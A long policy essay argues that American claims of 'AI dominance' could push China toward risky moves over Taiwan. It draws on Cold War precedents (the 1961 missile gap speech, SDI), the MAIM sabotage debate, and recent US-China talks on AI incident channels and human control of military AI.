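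Jervis gives reasons to take the danger seriously. He thinks states are much more likely to go to war because they fear the consequences of not fighting than because they are tempted by victory. Austria-Hungary and Germany went to war in 1914 largely because they thought events were moving against them. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because its military position was getting worse, even though its army put the chance of victory at 50% and its navy expected to lose half its ships.

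According to Jervis, the worst combination is confidence about winning now together with pessimism about diplomacy and the later military balance. These judgements are logically separate, but leaders who can't bear the future they expect may convince themselves that they can win today. In the example, a frightened leader could raise an honest estimate of the chance of winning from 30% to 40%. American speeches about the future might then raise China's estimate of its current chances, although nothing had changed in the Taiwan Strait.

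Supporters of deterrence can reasonably reply that the United States should strengthen Taiwan before promising superiority. If an attack would clearly fail this year, predictions about 2031 give China no reason to attack this year. The United States could also say less until the new forces were ready. American intelligence suggests that the odds of a successful landing are already poor, so the incentive to act early is probably weaker for an invasion than for a blockade or a campaign of sabotage. Those need less preparation and risk less if they fail, so Beijing might be more willing to try one before the promised superiority arrived.

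### Getting through the uncertain years faster

In her Perry World House essay, Sarah Kreps favors reaching AGI sooner to shorten the ambiguous period before it. She compares that period with 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises safer once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and to predict how a rival would interpret their next move. If each side's systems made similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to surprise each other. She pictures many separate simulation systems that share some technical standards, because she considers a single system run by the United Nations implausible.

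Her argument assumes that governments can watch each other's progress, at least through published test results and the amount of computing power each uses. It also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On that timetable, going faster could remove a decade or more of uncertainty.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. He expects competing companies and countries to neglect safety. As a sign that companies already do, he notes that they once held some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right about the date, there is little delay before release left to cut and very little time to agree on shared tests.

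Kreps would answer that countries should combine speed with transparency, by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. She admits that China might prefer secrecy, and that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma because a country that opened up could lose out to one that stayed secret. She hopes that even rivals have an interest in avoiding a catastrophic mistake, and so might reveal a little at a time.

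Kreps doesn't defend dominance rhetoric, and her argument offers little support for it. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon for the first country to get it. She welcomes the White House AI Action Plan's support for open models, which anyone can inspect. But the plan's opening line about "global dominance" describes the kind of race that gives governments a reason to hide their work.

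### What to show and what to hide

A government that wants its AI to deter anyone has to reveal some of what that AI can do. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain that this can backfire because some capabilities, unlike tanks, work only while they are secret. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After spies revealed this, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain some of the ability it had lost.

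An AI capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. If a government announces the capability without proof, the rival may assume the government is bluffing. Demonstrating it is more convincing, but also helps the rival defend itself.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they might be able to replace it and when the adversary may struggle to counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. It was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly cheaply, so secrecy made sense. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner.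 The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures.

Deception can sometimes provide both benefits. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked, but apparently fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes similarly recommends showing what a weapon can do while keeping the technical details secret.

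An AI model that can break into military networks raises the same problem. If American officials named the flaws it had found in Chinese systems, Chinese engineers would fix them. But if the model could keep finding new flaws, Washington could demonstrate its general skill on other software without revealing those in Chinese systems. The skill would then be replaceable in Green and Long's sense, because losing one way in would still leave others. Reports of anxiety in Beijing suggest that Anthropic's Mythos may already have had some deterrent effect. However, China could respond by using AI to find and repair its own flaws. Unlike a stealth bomber, the model could also have its abilities copied through distillation.

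A general promise of dominance, like revealing a capability, gives Chinese leaders a reason to take broad countermeasures, such as making more of their own chips and protecting their networks. But it lacks most of the benefits of revealing a capability, because it shows them nothing that would make an attack fail. The American companies and officials who make these promises would probably do more to deter an attack by demonstrating one working defence.

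### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang made the opposite argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project before it could finish. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that other countries "would not stand idly by" if the United States neared a monopoly on power.

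MAIM shares a starting point with dominance rhetoric. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises the argument as beginning with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. But MAIM concludes that Washington itself would be deterred, because a credible American bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. The same threat would apply to a Chinese project.

In an article for IAPS, Oscar Delaney reduces the argument to three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

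| Premise | Probability | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Its nuclear weapons would probably still deter the United States |
| China would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months or more | 60% | It would fear escalation, or hope to catch up |
| The United States would back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Hawks might win the argument, or AI development might survive the attacks |

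Multiplying these numbers, which are one researcher's guesses, gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would restrain the United States. They also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would continue regardless, which is the case in which a war would be most likely.

Dominance rhetoric could make matters worse. It gives Beijing more reason to fear an American superintelligence, and it makes it harder for a president who has promised to win to back down, because that would look like surrender. Suppose it raised the first two probabilities to 80% and 70% and cut the third to 40%. The chance that MAIM would restrain the United States would fall slightly, to about 22%. The chance of sabotage that failed to stop the Americans would double, to about 34%.

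MAIM also lacks a clear red line. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and a company could add computing power so gradually that no single addition seemed worth a crisis. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down over a NATO country, but they would probably take more risks if they knew nobody would shoot. He also expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how serious China was and leave time to negotiate.

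But China would have to know what it was sabotaging. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A government that underestimated its rival's progress might act too late. If it overestimated that progress, which boasts make more likely, it could start a crisis over an ordinary commercial model.

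Delaney's advice shows how badly MAIM fits with a policy of dominance. To make MAIM work, Delaney recommends building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that attacks on them would kill fewer people, and keeping their security weak enough for rivals to see inside. If the United States would rather race, Delaney recommends hardening the data centres and threatening severe retaliation. A president who promises dominance seems unlikely to leave the laboratories open to Chinese spies.

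Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr and Mueller have since helped to develop alternatives that depend less on threats of sabotage. Mazarr set out his in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. They trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

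Resilience has an advantage over threats of retaliation because it can deter attackers who would never be identified. Mueller notes in the Perry World House collection that a country may not be able to tell who sabotaged it, and so may not know whom to punish. A well-protected data centre deters attackers anyway. But it could also alarm Beijing, because China would have no limited way to stop an American project that it considered a threat to its survival. Protection is safest if Beijing doesn't expect the project to give the United States a decisive advantage.

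### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

James Fearon argues that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, China could answer any threat to its survival by raising the risk of nuclear war, however rich or well armed AGI had made the United States. His argument therefore gives Beijing a reason not to expect such a threat.

The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but has still failed to make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon expects AGI to add little to this kind of leverage, so a large American lead probably wouldn't force Beijing to accept terms on anything it considered vital. By the same reasoning, Beijing wouldn't need to attack Taiwan or sabotage data centres to escape American domination. Fearon concludes that Americans, too, have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will get AGI first.

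Nuclear weapons would not make a war over Taiwan impossible. Fearon lists Taiwan among the places where nuclear powers might care enough to run serious risks. His argument is much stronger against the claim that one country will use AI to rule the world than against the claim that AI could affect a war over Taiwan.

Chinese leaders may also be less confident in their nuclear weapons than Fearon is. Delaney lists the same obstacles to a disarming strike, including the dozens of warheads that might survive it, but still estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to become almost powerless. If American claims about AI made Beijing doubt that it could retaliate, Fearon expects that Beijing would work to restore that ability.

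Such countermeasures can be effective, but they can also be dangerous. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, partly because it was concerned about American missile defences and Washington's withdrawal from the treaty that limited them. If Beijing believed American boasts about AI, it could build similar weapons, and it would still have them if the boasts turned out to be wrong.

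## Two Cold War precedents: the 1961 missile speech and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Washington twice told Soviet leaders that it was far ahead of them, or soon would be. Enough Soviet records are now open to show roughly how those leaders reacted. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration said, correctly, that the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan promised to defend against Soviet missiles with a system that nobody yet knew how to build.

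In each case it matters whether Moscow believed the American claim, whether the United States already had the capability it claimed, and whether there was a cheap way to counter it. Moscow's response also matters, because the spiral model predicts that it would hurry to act, while the deterrence model predicts that it would give way.

### The missile gap

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted first, claiming that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. From 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this predicted "missile gap". In 1961 the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a panel of historians and a former intelligence officer.

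One of the panellists, the historian Tim Naftali, said that Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to spend less on his armed forces and more on consumers. He bluffed because he feared the Americans would exploit his weakness if they discovered it. The bluff made his position worse by encouraging the United States to build more missiles. By the time satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap, the American programme had so much political support that Kennedy had trouble cutting it.

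### What Gilpatric said

Kennedy's officials knew by about March 1961 that the United States was ahead. That summer Khrushchev demanded a settlement over Berlin by the end of the year, and in August East Germany built the wall. In October Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress in Moscow that he would test a 50-megaton bomb. Kennedy wanted to answer him while the congress was still meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*.

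Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave that answer to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium ones, and tens of thousands of short- and long-range nuclear delivery vehicles. He said that the United States could answer a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in it, and that any move that provoked such a reply would be "an act of self-destruction".

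Counts of the two arsenals vary, but both of those cited here put the Soviet Union far behind. The American Prospect (1994) gives the United States 185 ICBMs and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs in the autumn of 1961. *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), an internal CIA study, estimated that in the spring of 1962 Moscow would have believed the United States had 110 to 125 missiles, counting both ICBMs and missiles on submarines at sea. It estimated that the Soviet Union had fewer than 50 launchers.

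In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric said he wanted the speech to convince Moscow that the United States would meet any threat in Berlin, and to persuade America's allies to build up their conventional forces. Kennedy read the speech beforehand, his national security adviser drafted parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Kennedy also hoped to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating.

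Khrushchev had no reason to doubt the main claim, since he knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too and were willing to say so in public. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told the congress two days later that the threat "does not frighten us", according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

Khrushchev sounded more worried in private. Naftali, citing Soviet records released in the early 2000s, said that Khrushchev told the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called) that war was now possible. He expected the Americans to do what he had been doing and use their weapons to frighten the other side into concessions.

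He had some grounds for fear. Burr's documents show that in September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied a limited first strike on the handful of Soviet ICBMs, for use if the Berlin crisis turned violent. Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war, and Gilpatric spoke only of retaliation. But a force that could retaliate on that scale could do even more damage by striking first.

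### From the speech to Cuba

By mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to correct the imbalance by the end of the year, according to a Soviet source whom the CIA considered reliable. He could not do this with ICBMs, because Soviet factories could not have produced another 40 by the autumn "at any price". But he had plenty of medium-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 60 to 70 ICBMs at home by the end of 1962, so 40 launchers in Cuba would have increased the number of missiles able to hit the United States by roughly 57% to 67%.

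Naftali thinks the speech pushed Khrushchev into a year of pressure on the United States that ended in the Cuban missile crisis. He finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested a private warning, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to Khrushchev. They could have used it to tell him that his bluff had failed without announcing it to his allies and rivals.

Other accounts give the speech less weight. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, reported that many Soviet officials privately conceded that the main aim of putting missiles in Cuba was to make up for their shortage of ICBMs. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Garthoff (1988) also reports that Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was Khrushchev's deputy, stressed the wish to protect Cuba, where an American-backed force of exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. A former aide to Khrushchev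 traced the idea to a conversation in the Crimea, where Malinovsky pointed across the Black Sea and mentioned the American missiles in Turkey.

That conversation took place in April or May 1962, about six months after Gilpatric spoke. In March Kennedy had said that the United States might in some circumstances use nuclear weapons first, and the CIA thought this remark troubled Khrushchev more than the prospect of an American attack on Cuba. The Americans were also adding missiles quickly. The imbalance would have worried Khrushchev even without Gilpatric's speech, so it is hard to say how much the speech added to his concern.

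The Cold War International History Project (2024) has published Khrushchev's own explanation, which he gave to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962. It is valuable because he gave it within days of the events, but he was speaking to an ally and justifying a retreat, so it can't settle the question either.

The CIA study offers some support for the deterrence model. According to the study, American restraint encouraged Khrushchev. Kennedy had refused to send American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs landing, accepted the Berlin Wall and been reluctant to intervene in Laos, so Khrushchev expected him to accept missiles in Cuba as well. Kennedy had given several warnings, but they were general and didn't mention Cuba.

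Both models seem to explain part of what happened. The imbalance gave Khrushchev a reason to hurry, and American restraint made him think he could get away with it. Gilpatric's speech probably added to the urgency by exposing the bluff that had hidden Soviet weakness. A leader who felt just as weak but expected the Americans to resist might have chosen something safer.

Gilpatric's speech can't explain why nobody fought over Berlin, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline on 17 October, four days earlier. American strength had a clearer effect a year later, when Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba because he thought an attack on the island was imminent. By then Kennedy had made a specific demand and assembled the forces to enforce it. He also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey, so threats weren't the only reason Khrushchev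 retreated.

Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba rather than starting a war to stop the Americans from getting further ahead. The CIA concluded that he saw little risk of an attack on Cuba or the Soviet Union, and thought he could withdraw the missiles if the plan went wrong. If the case applies to Taiwan, a desperate Chinese attack is less of a worry than a shortcut that Beijing wrongly considers safe.

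### Reagan's promise

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a system to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The following year his government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, to research defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. None of the defences Reagan had described was ready to use.

Soviet leader Yuri Andropov answered within days by accusing Washington of driving an arms race. The Soviets complained that a shield would take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Even a shield that couldn't stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. American intelligence reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

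For years writers on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The papers show much less alarm in 1983 than Andropov expressed in public. The commission that oversaw weapons programmes planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of that year, none of them on anything linked to Reagan's proposal.

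Soviet scientists were sceptical for good reason. In the 1970s their country had tried to build lasers to shoot down warheads, and had given up in 1978 when the lasers didn't perform well enough. After Reagan's speech the same commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess weapons of this kind. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. Velikhov also organised another group, which worked with American scientists and published its doubts.

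### The war scare of 1983

The autumn of 1983 was nevertheless one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and a few weeks later a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. In November, in an exercise called Able Archer 83, NATO commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

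People still disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. A presidential advisory board took the scare much more seriously in a secret 1990 report. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that later accounts of Able Archer exaggerated Soviet fears.

SDI was at most a small part of the cause. Soviet intelligence services had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, two years before Reagan's speech. Moscow was more worried about new American missiles in Europe, which could hit Soviet territory at very short notice and began to arrive in November 1983. Podvig writes that Soviet officials saw these missiles, the modernisation of American nuclear forces and the proposed shield as a coordinated attempt to change the balance.

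A promise that Soviet experts didn't expect to come true could therefore still make other American actions look more sinister. Talk of AI dominance could make the chip controls look more sinister in the same way.

### Copying the programme, then finding something cheaper

The Soviet defence industry welcomed Reagan's idea because it could use the American programme to argue for its own projects. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons, so that the technology would be ready by 1995 if the country needed it. Few of the projects were new. The ministries put existing rockets, satellites and even the Mir space station into one of the packages, probably to protect their budgets.

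One of these projects was Skif, an anti-satellite laser in development since 1976. The government ordered its builders to launch a mock-up sooner than planned, but by early 1987 the political leadership had begun to see the project as an obstacle to arms control. Officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The mock-up launched in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on Skif had stopped by September.

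Soviet engineers had meanwhile found cheaper answers. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for plans to overcome an American shield. The Defence Council received two programmes the following July:

- One would have made missiles harder to stop, by shortening the time their engines burned, rotating them so that lasers would heat them less, and adding decoys and manoeuvring warheads.
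- The other would have attacked the satellites on which the shield depended.

Most of this relied on technology that Soviet industry already had. The engineers also studied a version of their largest ICBM with eight second stages, which would have given the defence many more targets soon after launch. The government meant the missile programme as insurance in case arms talks failed or the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. It carried out none of those measures.

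Some of the other projects lasted much longer than SDI. In 1990, Soviet engineers tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences. Russia kept the design and tested it again in 2004, as part of its response to a later American missile defence system.

### Whether SDI forced concessions

Many supporters of SDI believe it helped win the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a competition it couldn't afford. The view in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* is milder. Yonas, its author and the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that SDI played some part in ending the Cold War.

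The history of the arms talks is compatible with this. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the new American missiles reached Europe, and agreed a year later to return. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, made SDI a central issue at his summits with Reagan in Geneva and Reykjavik. At Reykjavik he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. In December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had not given up SDI.

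Podvig interprets the same events differently. Soviet negotiators returned to the talks with much the same positions they had held in 1983, and internal Soviet estimates didn't specifically take account of SDI until about 1985. He found no sign that Moscow considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. In his view, the Soviet leadership wanted arms cuts for its own reasons and saw SDI as an obstacle to those cuts.

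The offer at Reykjavik looks very much like a proposed trade, and Kataev's papers, which come mainly from officials concerned with weapons, may not record everything Gorbachev feared. But Podvig has good evidence against the economic argument. The most expensive Soviet projects were older than SDI, most of the new ones stayed on paper, and officials didn't seriously discuss moving military spending to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI.

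Podvig also argues that countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. The dates fit this only loosely, because Gorbachev agreed to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles in February 1987, five months before the Defence Council received the finished countermeasure plans. But several of the countermeasure projects dated from 1984 or earlier, so he could have known in outline that SDI could be defeated. If Podvig is right, Moscow became more flexible as it grew less afraid of the American programme, whereas the case for using SDI as pressure assumes that fear made it more flexible.

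The programme also strengthened the Soviet officials and companies that wanted an arms race. The political leadership had trouble resisting them until the talks gave it an alternative to offer. The Chinese participant described a similar problem when telling Samm Sacks that the Action Plan made things harder for supporters of AI safety.

### How far the cases apply to AI

| | Gilpatric's speech, 1961 | SDI, 1983 | Claims of AI dominance |
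|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rival believe it? | Yes, it knew its own weakness | It took the intention seriously, but its scientists doubted the technology | Beijing believes the US wants to hold China back; there is little sign that it expects a decisive advantage |
| Existing or promised? | Existing, and growing | Promised | Leading models exist; the decisive advantage is a promise |
| Was there a cheap countermove? | Yes, medium-range missiles in Cuba | Yes, decoys and attacks on satellites | Partly: open models, distillation and Chinese-made chips |
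| Did it act sooner or give way? | It acted sooner, then gave way to a specific threat | It planned countermeasures and later dropped its demand | It has built up its own industry, without an obvious rush |

One of the two Soviet countermoves was much more dangerous than the other. Engineers could work on decoys at home for years, and the United States had no reason to go to war over them. Putting missiles in Cuba was faster, but they were close to Florida and Khrushchev had to hide them. Making chips and releasing open models are much more like the decoys. If Washington closes off these routes one by one, as it began to do with rented computing power in November 2026, the routes left to Beijing may be slower or more dangerous.

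The promise of SDI was also a milder test than a promise of AI dominance could be. A shield that might exist in 2000 gave Moscow plenty of time to prepare, so it had little incentive to strike before the United States gained the promised superiority. Chinese advisers who doubt that AGI is close are in roughly Velikhov's position, but they are judging systems that already work and keep improving. If they are wrong, Beijing might have much less than 17 years to respond.

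The people making the promises are different too. The president and the secretary of state approved Gilpatric's speech, and their government controlled the weapons. When the Air Force asked for thousands of Minuteman ICBMs, the civilians at the Pentagon recommended 1,000, and Kennedy accepted. SDI depended on federal money, so Congress could have ended it. An American AI executive, by contrast, can promise dominance without consulting anyone in Washington, and private companies would go on building AI for profit even if the president asked them to say less about it.

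Taiwan has no counterpart in either case. American officials were prepared to risk war over West Berlin, but the city made no parts for their missiles, so Khrushchev could not have slowed the Minuteman programme by seizing it. Because Taiwan makes AI hardware, a fear of falling behind could lead more directly to war than it could in 1961.

An AI gap might also be harder to disprove than the missile gap was. The missile gap frightened Americans for about four years, until satellite photographs of suspected launch sites failed to show the expected Soviet ICBMs. Some Air Force officers still suggested that a medieval tower in Siberia might conceal a missile, but they lost the argument because nothing around the tower could have supplied or controlled one. Photographs could not settle an argument about AI in this way, so either government could believe in a gap for years after it had closed,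 or even if it had never existed.

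## Reassurance: what it would take and whether Beijing could believe it

Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba because he feared an attack, but Kennedy had also promised not to invade the island if the missiles were removed. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why threats need promises like this one. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the other person stops. If they think he will shoot anyway, they have no reason to stop and may do better to rush him.

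Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen applied this to Taiwan in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article that builds on Christensen's earlier case for combining threats with assurances. They proposed that Washington help Taiwan arm itself while American officials kept saying that they don't support independence and would accept any peaceful settlement that people in Taiwan agreed to. Glaser and her co-authors also criticised officials who described Taiwan as a strategic asset, because if the United States needs the island for its own security, Beijing can expect it to oppose even a peaceful unification.

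That criticism applies to chips too. American dependence on TSMC may persuade Beijing that Washington would fight for Taiwan, but it also suggests that Washington could never accept Beijing's control of the island. A single speech about AI chips can therefore lead Beijing to take the threat to fight more seriously while trusting American assurances less.

### What dominance rhetoric leaves out

In AI, the promise would be something like "if you leave Taiwan and American data centres alone, we will not use AI to subjugate you". Dominance rhetoric contains no such promise, because nothing in it depends on what China does. The Action Plan's goal is "global dominance" whether or not China attacks anyone, and "whoever wins AI wins" implies that restraint would not protect the loser.

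Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders rate an attack on Taiwan at −30, American domination at −100 and being left alone at 0. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an attack would remove any danger of domination. If they think holding back carries a 20% chance of American domination, it is worth −20 to them, which is better than −30, so they don't attack.

Now suppose Washington strengthens its forces and boasts about its AI. The stronger forces lower the value of an attack to −40, but the boasts raise the expected chance of domination to 45%, so holding back is worth −45. Chinese leaders would then attack even though Taiwan was better defended. Washington could prevent this by making an attack even less attractive, or by making it safer for China to hold back.

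### Three proposals

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expected rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so he expects no single moment when one side has to strike or submit.

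His alternative has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- Washington would improve its intelligence about AI in China and elsewhere, including accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- It would make its data centres, infrastructure and wider society much harder to disrupt.

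Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He compares it with the forces that let each Cold War superpower retaliate after a nuclear attack, which left the other side with little reason to strike first. Washington would have to publicly replace hints of sabotage with a formal doctrine against it. It would also spend more on defence against sabotage and put less effort into devising its own.

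A promise not to attack Chinese laboratories would not rule out dominating China, because a United States far ahead in AI might have no need to attack them. Mazarr comes closest to proposing a promise not to dominate when he asks Washington to use its new capabilities in ways that don't suggest it means to subjugate others, but he doesn't specify what that would rule out. His proposals are also in tension, because he wants the United States to be open about its posture while hiding and dispersing parts of its AI infrastructure. Chinese analysts who lost track of the data centres might find the openness less convincing.

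Frelinger and Mueller ask less of both governments. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, the United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter Chinese weapons that use AI. The goal is to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win or slow it. The United States would not need Beijing's agreement to carry out the strategy.

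Rideout would change American speeches a good deal, because a government that plans to survive coming second can't keep saying that second place means ruin. The strategy would also calm Washington directly, since officials who expected to survive a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent one. But it includes no promise to Beijing, so Chinese leaders would benefit mainly from facing a less frightened rival. They would have to build their own version to feel equally secure.

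The easiest change would be to the wording. Washington could say that it wants sufficient AI to defend itself and its allies, instead of dominance. Richard Nixon did something similar with nuclear weapons in January 1969, when he told reporters that he preferred "sufficiency" to "superiority". Mazarr's nearest phrase is "staying even in AI progress". Sufficiency is at least a goal that Washington and Beijing could both reach, whereas only one of them can be ahead.

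The word "sufficiency" would mean little without a change in policy. The United States began putting several warheads on individual missiles the year after Nixon used the word, and Moscow had better evidence of American restraint in 1972, when the two countries signed limits on missile defences. For AI, sufficiency would mean saying how large a lead the United States needs and which chip controls it could relax once it had that lead. Officials who want the gap in computing power to keep growing would have to explain why the United States needs a larger lead.

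### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi reached the first understanding in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and for caution in developing military AI. The Chinese government's summary repeated this, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

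The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. It still removed one thing each side might have feared about the other, and both governments put it in writing.

When they met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a formal AI dialogue, which China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the following week (SCMP, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls.

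The leaders met at the White House four days later. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. China confirmed both in its statement and said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

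The leaders described the same talks differently. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should develop their own strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports that he also wanted competition to be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" that one side wins and the other loses. Xi came close to asking for the promise that dominance rhetoric leaves out. Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

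By mid-November the incident channel still wasn't working, and officials were relying on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

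The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added two rather vague things. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent did not expect competition over AI to affect the agreement.

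Bessent's version goes well beyond the 2024 understanding because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the summit. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning the armed forces (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions). For now, the only public source for the military promise is one American official's television interview, though Xi may have agreed to more in private than Xinhua published.

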